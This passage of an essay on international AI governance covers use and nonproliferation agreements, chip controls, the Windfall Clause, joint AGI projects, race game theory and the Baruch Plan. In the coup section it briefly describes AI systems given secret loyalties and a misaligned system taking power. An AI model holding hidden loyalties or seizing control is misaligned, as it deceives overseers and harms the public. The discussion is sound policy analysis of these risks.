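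When outsiders take up a research task, a company can move only the people it already has on it. If it employs five people on inspection tools and outsiders do the work of 30, it can move at most five, and the world still gains the work of at least 25. This favours outside work on research that companies neglect. Outsiders also rarely have access to unreleased models, so their work replaces a company's own less fully than the example assumes. Some outside work may even make companies spend more. If a public test showed that a model was suppressing news, its maker might have to assign people to the problem whom it would rather use elsewhere.

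## Agreements on use, spread and power

Inspection tools and bargaining methods are useful only if governments and companies make promises that somebody can check. The proposed promises restrict how people use controllable AI, who may build it, or who controls it and profits from it. Each kind fails in a different situation, and a test case for each shows where it has to be combined with the others.

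### Promises about use

In a use agreement, governments could promise each other not to let AI launch nuclear weapons or shut down another country's power grid. A developer can set conditions on how a customer uses its AI, as OpenAI did in its contract with the US Department of War. A government can also limit its own use of AI by law, for instance by forbidding the police to track political opponents with it.

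States have good reasons to want such promises from each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, warns that AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that states rely on to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A state that expects to lose this ability may strike first.

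The strategy recommends crisis hotlines and human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. It puts less weight on approval of every small engagement, out of concern that officers would simply keep clicking "accept". A promise to require approval only for severe or escalatory attacks is easier to keep than a ban on military AI, because it puts an army at little disadvantage in battle.

Breaches are hard to detect, however. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but the same model on the same servers can switch from looking for tax fraud to drawing up a list of dissidents within a day, and an inspector who counts computer chips would notice no difference.

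#### A government that behaves well abroad

A government could sign a treaty against AI attacks on other states, keep it, and still use obedient AI at home to read its opponents' messages, find material for blackmailing judges and identify officers who might refuse orders. The other signatories would have received everything the treaty promised them. They could protest or impose sanctions, but treaties between states depend heavily on reciprocity. Each side keeps its promise because the other could stop keeping its own, and dissidents have no comparable threat to make.

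Domestic promises therefore depend on people inside the country who can refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could get round these people. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the state until the coup. Or a few people could keep the best systems for planning, hacking or weapons design to themselves, leaving everybody else without a defence.

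Forethought wants developers and governments to set rules against such uses, build those rules into the systems, and spread access and oversight among several institutions. Built-in rules can address open loyalty, because a military AI could refuse an unlawful order as a conscientious officer would. They do little against a secret loyalty, which outside auditors would have to find by examining how the system was trained. To counter exclusive access, a parliament or court may need capable AI of its own.

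An AI that refuses a president's unlawful orders is aligned with the law rather than with the president. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes similar duties for AI agents in general, which would owe reasonable care to the public and loyalty to the person they work for. Much criminal law depends on what the accused intended, and it is unclear how to apply that to a machine. Developers could instead prevent an AI from carrying out acts the law forbids, whatever its intentions.

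Requiring AI to refuse illegal orders would stop an official from using it to commit a crime, but it wouldn't stop a government that changes the law first or orders the developer to remove the restriction. The restriction is safer if nobody can change it alone. For example, changing a military system's rules might need the consent of a parliamentary committee and a court as well as the defence ministry. An agreement on such restrictions also depends on good alignment methods.

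Alignment would also largely remove one obstacle to a coup, the risk that the plotters' AI takes power for itself. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take over.

### Limits on spread

A nonproliferation agreement reduces the number of people who could break a use agreement. The usual model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else or help others make them. The other members promise not to acquire any, and they let inspectors check their nuclear material.

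In return, those members keep the right to civilian nuclear technology and to trade in it. The five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, which implies that the inequality between members is temporary.

Almost every state has joined the treaty, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built them, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Access to peaceful nuclear technology has also helped countries towards a weapon. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals.

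An equivalent bargain for AI would offer medical, scientific and commercial benefits to states that agree not to build the most capable systems. These benefits are harder to separate from the danger than those of nuclear power. Reactor fuel usually needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas an AI that helps design a vaccine may also help design a virus. A holder of such a system would therefore probably sell access through its own servers, where it can refuse requests, rather than hand over a copy. This would make customers more dependent than buyers of reactor fuel, who can stockpile it, because they could lose access to the AI overnight.

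#### Chips, weights and safeguards

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies nonproliferation to terrorists and rogue states rather than to rival great powers. It argues that threats can influence the intentions of great powers because they have a lot to lose, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so great powers have to limit those actors' capabilities.

The strategy would treat advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium:

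- Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer.
- Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips they found with the declared inventory.
- Chips could measure how long signals take to reach them from several known points. This would locate them to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country they are in.
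- Chips could also need regular authorisation and stop working without it, like a stolen phone that its owner has locked.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies it can use it indefinitely and remove its safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that companies protect their weights against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated staff. It argues that protection against the most capable states would take years and drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

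They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. For models the public can use, they recommend filters on requests and answers, identity checks, government testing and liability for developers. A virologist could get access to hazardous material only after an identity check.

These measures address crime and terrorism but leave the great powers with their own systems. They weaken over time, as better methods let people build the same capability with fewer chips. According to the paper, nonproliferation is not a permanent solution to misuse, but it should give governments time to strengthen power grids and water systems and to stockpile protective equipment.

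#### A handful of holders

Herd thought that a handful of governments with AGI might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely. A hypothetical example shows why this is plausible. Suppose each government has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, through an attack, a coup or a theft of its system, and that these chances are independent. With five such governments, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5% in the first year but 63% over 20 years. With fifty, it reaches 63% in two years.

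Cutting the number of holders from five to two lowers the 20-year risk to 33%, which is still very high. Lowering it much further would also require making each holder less likely to abuse its power, which is the purpose of use agreements. However, a single holder has no rival to fear, so its chance of abusing its power may be much higher than 1%.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to keep the peace between a few powers. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting its training, then launch cyberattacks on cooling and power supplies, and in an extreme case bomb the data centres.

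According to the strategy, a powerful AI threatens its owner's rivals whether or not the owner keeps control of it. If that is right, states would still have a reason to go slowly with controllable AI, because they would fear sabotage. This would count against the claim that the dangers remaining after alignment don't delay deployment.

Rivals could easily find the largest data centres, but they would find it much harder to detect a government using an existing model to design weapons or watch its citizens. An attack on a data centre could also lead to a wider war. The standoff is not meant to last for decades, and the proposal predicts that states would accept inspections partly to make sabotage less likely.

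### Sharing the money

States and companies that lose the race, or agree not to run in it, will want to know what they get in return, and the simplest answer is money. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The money would benefit humanity broadly and repair damage caused by the AI that earned it, for instance by supporting people who lose their jobs.

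A company would owe more as its profits grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Each rate applies only to the profits within its band, as with income tax.

| Company's profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

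In the proposal's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, slightly less than a tenth of its profit.

A related report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggests 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold for a windfall. The small payments below that level would test whether the arrangement works and show that a company means to keep its promise.

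Signing early is cheap because the company will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues assume that a company has a 1% chance of reaching these profits by 2060 and would then pay the same sum every year forever. Discounting at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. At exactly 10%, the cost is closer to $1.1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford.

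This also helps with American company law, under which managers must act in the company's interest but have wide discretion over donations. Courts judge such decisions by what managers could expect when they made them. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for a company worth about $100 million earlier in 2005, but nobody could have counted on that result.

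O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall than a windfall clause. But they argue that a few companies are easier to persuade than a political majority, and that a clause could send money abroad, which national taxes rarely do.

Enforcement is the weak point, since a company could move its profits, exploit a loophole or refuse to pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, examines whether a court would order a company to keep its promise or award damages instead. It suggests that companies promise a special class of shares, because courts are more likely to order delivery of something the other party can't get elsewhere.

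#### What the clause does to a race

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that a windfall clause could also make a race safer. They added it to the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, in which each firm has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The firm with the highest capability minus s wins.

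Enmity, e, measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, from 0 (no worse than winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by an amount Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which earns it less than s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore hold its position as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which means that s can be at most

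Δ/e.

A leader has to cut corners on safety unless its lead is at least e.

A windfall clause makes the winner donate a share τ of the prize, so losing hurts less. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d is how bad firms consider the donation, on the same scale as enmity. Lower enmity lets the leader choose more safety.

The following table applies these formulas to a race with e = 0.5 and d = 0.4. A payoff of 1 means winning the whole prize without a disaster.

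| Leader's lead | Chance of avoiding disaster without a clause | Smallest pledge that removes the risk | Leader's payoff without a clause | Leader's payoff with that pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 87% | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 29% | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 100% | None needed | 1.00 | Below 1 with any pledge |

Leaders in close races gain a great deal by signing an agreement, even though they give away most of the prize. The gain shrinks as the lead grows, and a leader far enough ahead to be safe only loses by signing. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous, for instance when there are more competitors or the firms are closer together.

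In the model, cheaper safety lowers the risk of disaster and so reduces the benefit that firms get from a clause, which means that alignment may not make agreement easier. In the example that Bova and colleagues use, with e = 0.5 and two firms that don't yet know who is ahead, pledging the entire prize is worthwhile if d is at most about 0.4. The limit falls towards 0.25 as safety becomes so cheap that disaster nearly disappears. Bova and colleagues do not recommend making a race more dangerous to encourage firms to sign.

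They also claim that firms would rarely want to leave a clause once they learned who was ahead. That is reassuring about the race itself, but the model assumes that the winner pays afterwards. Both this paper and the original proposal acknowledge that enforcement is a problem, and Bova and colleagues add that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The model also considers only a disaster that safety work prevents, which leaves out deliberate misuse. A winner that gave away half its profits could still use obedient AI to rig an election.

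### Sharing control

Members of joint projects share decisions as well as money. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes one such project, Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications network. Members contributed capital and paid to use the system, and in return they received satellite services, a share of the earnings and free access to the technical information.

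Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at first. Its share would fall as new members joined, but never below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some European countries had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, some of these decisions needed only another 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans couldn't block those decisions forever.

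The founders had agreed to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

The United States shared control even though it had the technology and money to build the system alone. According to Forethought, American allies put no substantial pressure on it to do so. The United States wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a system imposed by one country would have defeated that purpose. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Unlike a military advantage, which usually shrinks when shared, a communications network becomes more useful as more countries join. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has greater military importance, but argues that the United States also depends more on its allies to build AGI than it did to build the communications system.

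#### A draft for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a detailed proposal on this history. Its author only tentatively favours such a project and says the specifics are almost certainly wrong.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, which would hire companies to build AGI. Other states that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. States that refused would lose access to AI trade. This arrangement is close to the nuclear bargain, but it adds a share of the equity.

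The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. All states that kept to the rules would share another 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing model weights, deploying a system or changing its basic values would take a two-thirds majority and the consent of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of at least five others.

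The proposal backs its promises with technical controls. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could unlock them without two thirds of the founders. A country that hosts a working system may still find a way to copy it while it runs, but these controls would make it much harder for the United States to take over the project.

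A joint project might also bring AGI sooner, because the proposal favours training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Its author would accept this risk in exchange for a large lead and the ability to stop at critical moments. A single project also concentrates power, leaving fewer rivals to notice if its members abused that power together.

#### The leader that expects to win

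In the race model, a government or company that is confident of reaching AGI first and of controlling it has no reason to sign a windfall clause. Under Forethought's proposal, such a leader would gain money and talent from its allies, but it may think it can get both without them.

The allies would then have to make going alone less attractive to the United States. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could withhold machines or components that chip production needs. Countries could forbid their citizens to work on American projects, close their markets or start an AI project of their own. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects states to behave differently if they believe they are about to lose all their influence. The threats may also not need to be very credible, because the proposal asks so little of the United States, which would keep a majority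 of votes and a veto over everything.

That makes the proposal more acceptable to the leader but leaves the leader in charge of most decisions. The founders' main protection is their control over weights and deployment. The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the leader's AI might be able to replace the foreign engineers and suppliers who gave its allies their bargaining power. Intelsat's members could renegotiate more safely because the United States could not use a satellite network to replace them.

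Leaders that are less certain of winning are easier to persuade, because a share of another's success would insure them against their own failure. A leader may also worry about its own successors. Forethought lists protection against excessive concentration of power among the reasons for the United States to join.

### How the agreements depend on one another

Limits on the spread of AI look like a monopoly to those who get no share of the power it brings. *Superintelligence Strategy* raises this objection to an American crash programme to build superintelligence, arguing that China would not wait for the United States to finish and dictate terms, and that the programme would invite sabotage or attack.

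Forethought's proposal could provoke a similar reaction. It encourages China to join and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But even if China bought all the shares open to newcomers, it would have about a quarter of the votes and could not block a major decision alone. Forethought accepts that China would be less likely to join than it would be to join a UN-led project, and that this could lead to racing or conflict.

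Agreements to share power also depend on limits on spread. A company can't give away a windfall if rivals with the same capability have competed its profits away, and votes in a joint project give members little control if some of them can build an equally good system elsewhere.

A hypothetical example shows how payments and deterrents work together. Suppose a joint project earns 120 units a year and pays 6 to each of ten states that have agreed not to build their own systems. Chip controls and the risk of sabotage would limit a state's net gain from breaking the agreement to 5, so all ten comply. If smuggling then becomes easier and that gain rises to 9, at least one state will build its own system. Competition halves the project's earnings and its payments, so the other nine have even less reason to comply.

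The project could prevent this by giving each state 10 units, or 100 of its 120 units in total. It could also tighten the chip controls until a state again gained less than 6 units by breaking the agreement. The tighter the controls, the less the project has to share to keep the agreement in place. If it shared nothing, the controls would have to be tight enough that every state would lose by building.

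Agreements on use depend on agreements on spread and power. Inspectors can watch a few data centres more easily than hundreds, and partners with a shutdown switch can stop a forbidden use that outsiders could only protest. Conversely, states will hesitate to give up their own systems if they expect the remaining holders to use AI against them, which is why Forethought's proposal includes the promise on sovereignty.

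Citizens are the least protected, because none of these agreements gives them a vote or the power to shut a system down. The partners in a joint project might refuse to deploy a system that one member wanted to use against its own people. But they might tolerate the abuse to keep the project together, or because they want to be free to do the same.

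## Whether agreement is easier before or after AI can be controlled

States' willingness to sign agreements on use, spread and power may depend on how dangerous AI is to the state that builds it. Alignment research changes that danger, and a game with invented numbers shows how this could make agreement harder.

### A game between two states

Two states each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to build superhuman AI or hold back. Whoever finishes first loses control of its AI with probability d, which is a catastrophe for both. Winning the race is worth 10, and a state gets 0 if its rival beats it or if a catastrophe happens. If both hold back, each gets 5. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the effort lowers each state's payoff by 1.

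Racing against a restrained rival has an expected value of 10 × (1 − d). Joint restraint is worth 5, so a state does better by racing only if d is below 0.5.

At d = 0.6, racing alone yields 4, which is less than a state gets when both hold back, so neither state wants to race if it expects the other to hold back. If it expects the other to race, it races too, because that yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Mutual trust is therefore enough to prevent a race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

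At d = 0.1, a state gets 9 if it races alone and 3.5 if both race. Each state now races whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it because each state would race even if it were sure the other wouldn't.

| Chance of losing control (d) | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff to each if both race | How sure a state must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back |
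|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 3.5 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | Certain |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | It holds back in any case |

Alignment research that lowers d from 0.6 to 0.1 thus rules out an agreement that trust could have sustained, but it may still leave both states better off. If trust fails at d = 0.6, each state's expected payoff is only 1, compared with 3.5 in a race at d = 0.1. Keeping the danger high is better for both only if trust has more than a 62.5% chance of holding.

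The switch comes at 0.5 because a catastrophe is no worse than defeat in the game. If each state's payoff from a catastrophe were -10 instead of 0, the switch would move to d = 0.25. The trust dilemma would then remain even if research cut the danger from 0.6 to 0.3.

Now suppose both states have promised that the winner will give the loser half the prize. At d = 0.1, a state that races alone gets 4.5, less than the 5 it gets if both hold back. If its rival races, it gets 4.5 by holding back and 3.5 by racing. Holding back is now best whatever the rival does, so sharing the prize can replace the danger as a reason to hold back.

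This works only if the winner keeps its promise. A state that secretly plans to keep everything still expects a payoff of 9 from racing alone. Even a state that intends to keep its promise will race if its rival races, unless it thinks the rival is at least about 56% likely to keep its promise too.

### The race as a problem of trust

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. The paper responds to Americans who want a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It accepts two of their assumptions: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care above all about survival. It then argues that if these assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

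In their example, the United States is 90% confident that it can control a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of disaster. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. If inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, it would hold back.

The danger of losing control in this example is only 10%, a level at which trust cannot produce joint restraint in the constructed game. The results differ because Katzke and Futerman's states want security, which they already have if nobody builds a superintelligence. If winning in the constructed game is worth 5, the same as joint restraint, then racing alone at d = 0.1 yields only 4.5. Trust is then enough again, though each state has to be about 71% sure that the other will hold back.

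Much therefore depends on whether governments want superintelligence for protection or for gain. The American government has talked about gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the government's aim of "global AI dominance" and President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders may exaggerate in public, but a rival that takes such statements seriously has less reason to trust those leaders.

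The political scientist James Fearon gives a different reason for doubt in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He thought it far-fetched that two states in a stag hunt would miss the better outcome if coordination were their only problem, since they could simply talk. If he is right, the lack of an agreement on superintelligence suggests that leaders do not believe in the danger, cannot check each other's compliance, or expect to gain from racing.

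Katzke and Futerman focus on whether states could check each other's compliance. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspections must show enough to prove that a state is complying without exposing its defences. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence could meet both conditions, because training it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Inspections would not have to be perfect either. For example, in the constructed game at d = 0.7, a state holds back even if it thinks there is only a 20% chance that its rival will.

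### Dangers that leaders perceive

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a more detailed game between two states, one of which may be ahead. Racing carries a fixed 15% risk of catastrophe, and the model varies how bad the states consider a catastrophe compared with the benefit of winning safely. If they consider it bad enough, both pause. If they consider it somewhat less bad, they face a trust dilemma, and if they consider it least bad, both race. Racing is most common when the two states are nearly tied.

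They also found that a clear leader may pause out of fear of a catastrophe while the weaker state races, seeing a small chance to overtake. An agreement would then have to restrain the weaker state, whose project may also be harder to notice. This case cannot arise in the constructed game, because its two states are identical.

States act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues believe that perceived danger is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and gained more than 30,000 signatures, and polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, these figures describe the views of scientists and the public, not of the governments that would have to make the agreement.

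Perceived danger can also fall before the real danger does. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made people treat deterrence as permanent. In the constructed game, suppose an alignment method makes d look like 0.1 when it is really 0.6. Both states then race, each expecting a payoff of 3.5 but getting 1 on average. Fear of the real danger might have led them to an agreement instead.

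Each state also acts on what it believes about its rival. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since it shows little of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. They warn that China may start racing if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. As evidence on the other side, Roussel and colleagues mention an announcement, reported by the American Enterprise Institute, by Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, of a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of a government's intentions, but in a trust dilemma a mistaken belief that the rival is racing is enough to start a race.

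### Reasons to agree early

The main reason to agree early is the shared danger. At d = 0.6, it makes a race unattractive even to a state that is sure to win. Another reason is that nobody yet knows who will win.

Suppose that at d = 0.1 one state has a 90% chance of finishing first if both race. The weaker state then does better by not racing, and the leader expects 9 units from racing alone. Restraint is worth 10 units to the two states together, so the leader will accept it only if it gets at least 9, which leaves the weaker state with at most 1. When the states are evenly matched, they can split the 10 units equally. Both deals are better than a race, but the equal split is easier to defend at home.

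Inspections would also be easier before anyone has controllable superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections partly because nobody has yet built superintelligence into an economy. Once hospitals, banks and armies depend on it, inspectors could not examine it without seeing much else that a state wants to hide. The companies and ministries that use it would also have a monopoly to defend.

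People within each country may also be easier to unite before it is clear who would control the technology. Citizens who trust their own government more than foreign ones may welcome its having nuclear weapons. But an obedient superintelligence would take orders from a few people, perhaps a president or the head of a company, and nearly everyone else has reason to want limits on those people. Once it exists, those few could more easily ignore everyone else.

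### Reasons to wait

Governments seldom make sacrifices over a technology they doubt. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence. A working system that its owners can demonstrate would make the stakes much harder to dismiss.

However, doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence can also help. In Roussel and colleagues' model, some uncertainty makes a pause more attractive because neither state can be confident that a sprint will succeed. Convincing evidence that superintelligence is possible might therefore make governments more willing to negotiate but also make winning look more achievable. Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous would probably help negotiators more than evidence that it is powerful.

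Trustworthy AI might also make agreements easier to reach and keep. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control and might be less prone than people to the emotions and misjudgements that lead to war. An AI inspector could in principle search a data centre's records and report only whether the owner had broken the rules, which would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

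For AI inspection to work, both governments would have to trust the same inspector, and an intent-aligned inspector would not reassure one government if the other operated it. They could train and examine the inspector together, but that would take a good deal of cooperation. Less capable systems might be good enough for many inspections, in which case negotiators would not have to wait for superintelligence to use AI inspectors.

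Rendall and colleagues also describe ways AI could make diplomacy harder. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so each side may think it is stronger. Automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and propaganda made with AI can deceive negotiators as well as the public.

The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for waiting. In 1972, when each could already destroy the other, the United States and the Soviet Union began signing the SALT agreements, which limited their arsenals. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* treats these agreements as a sign that bitter rivals can cooperate on questions of survival. Two states with controllable AI might reach a similar balance, but in the constructed game one state wins and the other has nothing left to bargain with.

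### The promise to share power later

Fearon's explanation of war shows why the loser of such a race would struggle to hold the winner to a promise. Because war is costly, there should always be a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. He argues that rational states may still fight because they hide or exaggerate their strength, or because they cannot bind themselves to keep the bargain. This second obstacle, the commitment problem, is especially serious when one state is about to become much stronger.

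For example, suppose two states divide something that yields 1 unit a year, and value each year at 90% of the year before, so the whole future is worth 10 units. Today each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the winner takes everything. From next year, the rising state's chance will be 90%. If they fight, each side loses 1 unit.

If the declining state fights now, it expects half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If it waits, a later war would give it a tenth of 10, minus 1, which is 0, so the rising state can then take everything without a fight. The rising state can offer at most all of this year's unit. The declining state therefore fights now, although a lasting equal split would have given both states 5 instead of 4.

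The rising state would gladly promise that split. But next year it would have no reason to keep its word, and both sides know this. In Fearon's model the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war now and later, δ is the weight that the states give to next year compared with this one, and c is the declining state's cost of war. Here the left side is 0.31 and the right side 0.01. The declining state need not expect an attack. It fears the peace that it would have to accept from a stronger neighbour.

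The winner in the constructed game is in the rising state's position. It would promise half the prize before the race, but the loser could do nothing afterwards if the winner kept everything. Alignment makes that promise harder to trust, because an AI that its owner cannot control gives the owner no dependable power to misuse. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to the run-up to advanced AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

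A treaty is no easier to enforce against the winner of an AI race if states sign it years beforehand rather than just afterwards. Early agreement helps with the commitment problem only if the states also divide the sources of power early, as Forethought's draft for a joint project does with data centres and encrypted weights. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too.

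Such transfers work best in small steps, because then no single step gives either side a reason to cheat or attack. Fearon finds that bargaining over territory breaks down only if the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in military strength. States can share computing power a little at a time, but a system that rapidly improves itself could give its owner such a jump.

Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could also allow countries to make binding promises. The AGI would have to carry out a treaty even after the country that owned it had changed its mind, whereas an intent-aligned system would follow the country's new wishes. The same ability would let a government bind itself to a threat, so it could aid blackmail as well as cooperation.

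### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it tried to negotiate over this new source of power. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this episode for lessons about technologies such as AI.

Some scientists had wanted to start earlier. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the danger of an arms race with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. The bomb was still secret, and neither leader acted on his proposal for openness with the Soviet Union. After Hiroshima, ideas that would have seemed naive became official policy within months. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January.

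In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write. An international authority would run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, including uranium mines, with plants spread over several countries. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. If a country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own. The plan was close to Fearon's remedy, since it divided the source of power in advance.

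Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the commission, changed the plan before he presented it on 14 June. He wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no great power able to veto it. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether international control or disarmament should come first. Baruch wanted the United States to give up its bombs only after inspections and international control were working. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls.

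Each side would have taken a serious risk by going first, because it would have given up its bargaining leverage before the other side had kept its promise. If the Soviet Union had opened its territory to inspectors, it would have exposed military secrets while the United States kept its bombs and could still refuse to disarm. If the United States had destroyed its bombs, the Soviet Union could have kept building one in secret and blocked inspections.

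A better sequence alone would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make it fail. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the American government had given up whatever hope it had. The talks had effectively failed by the end of that year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

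#### What carries over to AI

This history offers support for both sides of the argument about timing. Scientists who wanted an early agreement could not interest leaders while the weapon was unproven and secret. By the time the danger was obvious, one state had a monopoly and wanted others to accept controls before it gave anything up. American officials supported radical cooperation for less than a year.

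Later agreements were narrower. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology, and cites the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as the plan's successor. But 23 years passed between the Soviet test and the first SALT agreements, with an arms race and the Cuban missile crisis in between. If superintelligence can improve itself quickly, states may not have decades to find a balance.

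The analogy between atomic bombs and AI is weakest on loss of control, because a bomb does not act against its owner. The 1946 negotiations over the Baruch Plan therefore resemble negotiations held after alignment has succeeded, and they cannot show whether states would have agreed if their own bombs had been likely to act against them.

Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences. Private companies develop AI, and it already has great economic value, so a government that gave it up would lose that value as well as a weapon. Nuclear tests and materials are easier to detect than AI development. The value of a nuclear arsenal levels off once a state can be sure of striking back, whereas nobody knows of a similar limit for AI.

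Agreement on AI is easier in other respects, because today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and their economic systems are less opposed. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the 1946 attempt is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore pay more attention to how officials reasoned than to the failure itself.

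### Fear of a rival's obedient AI

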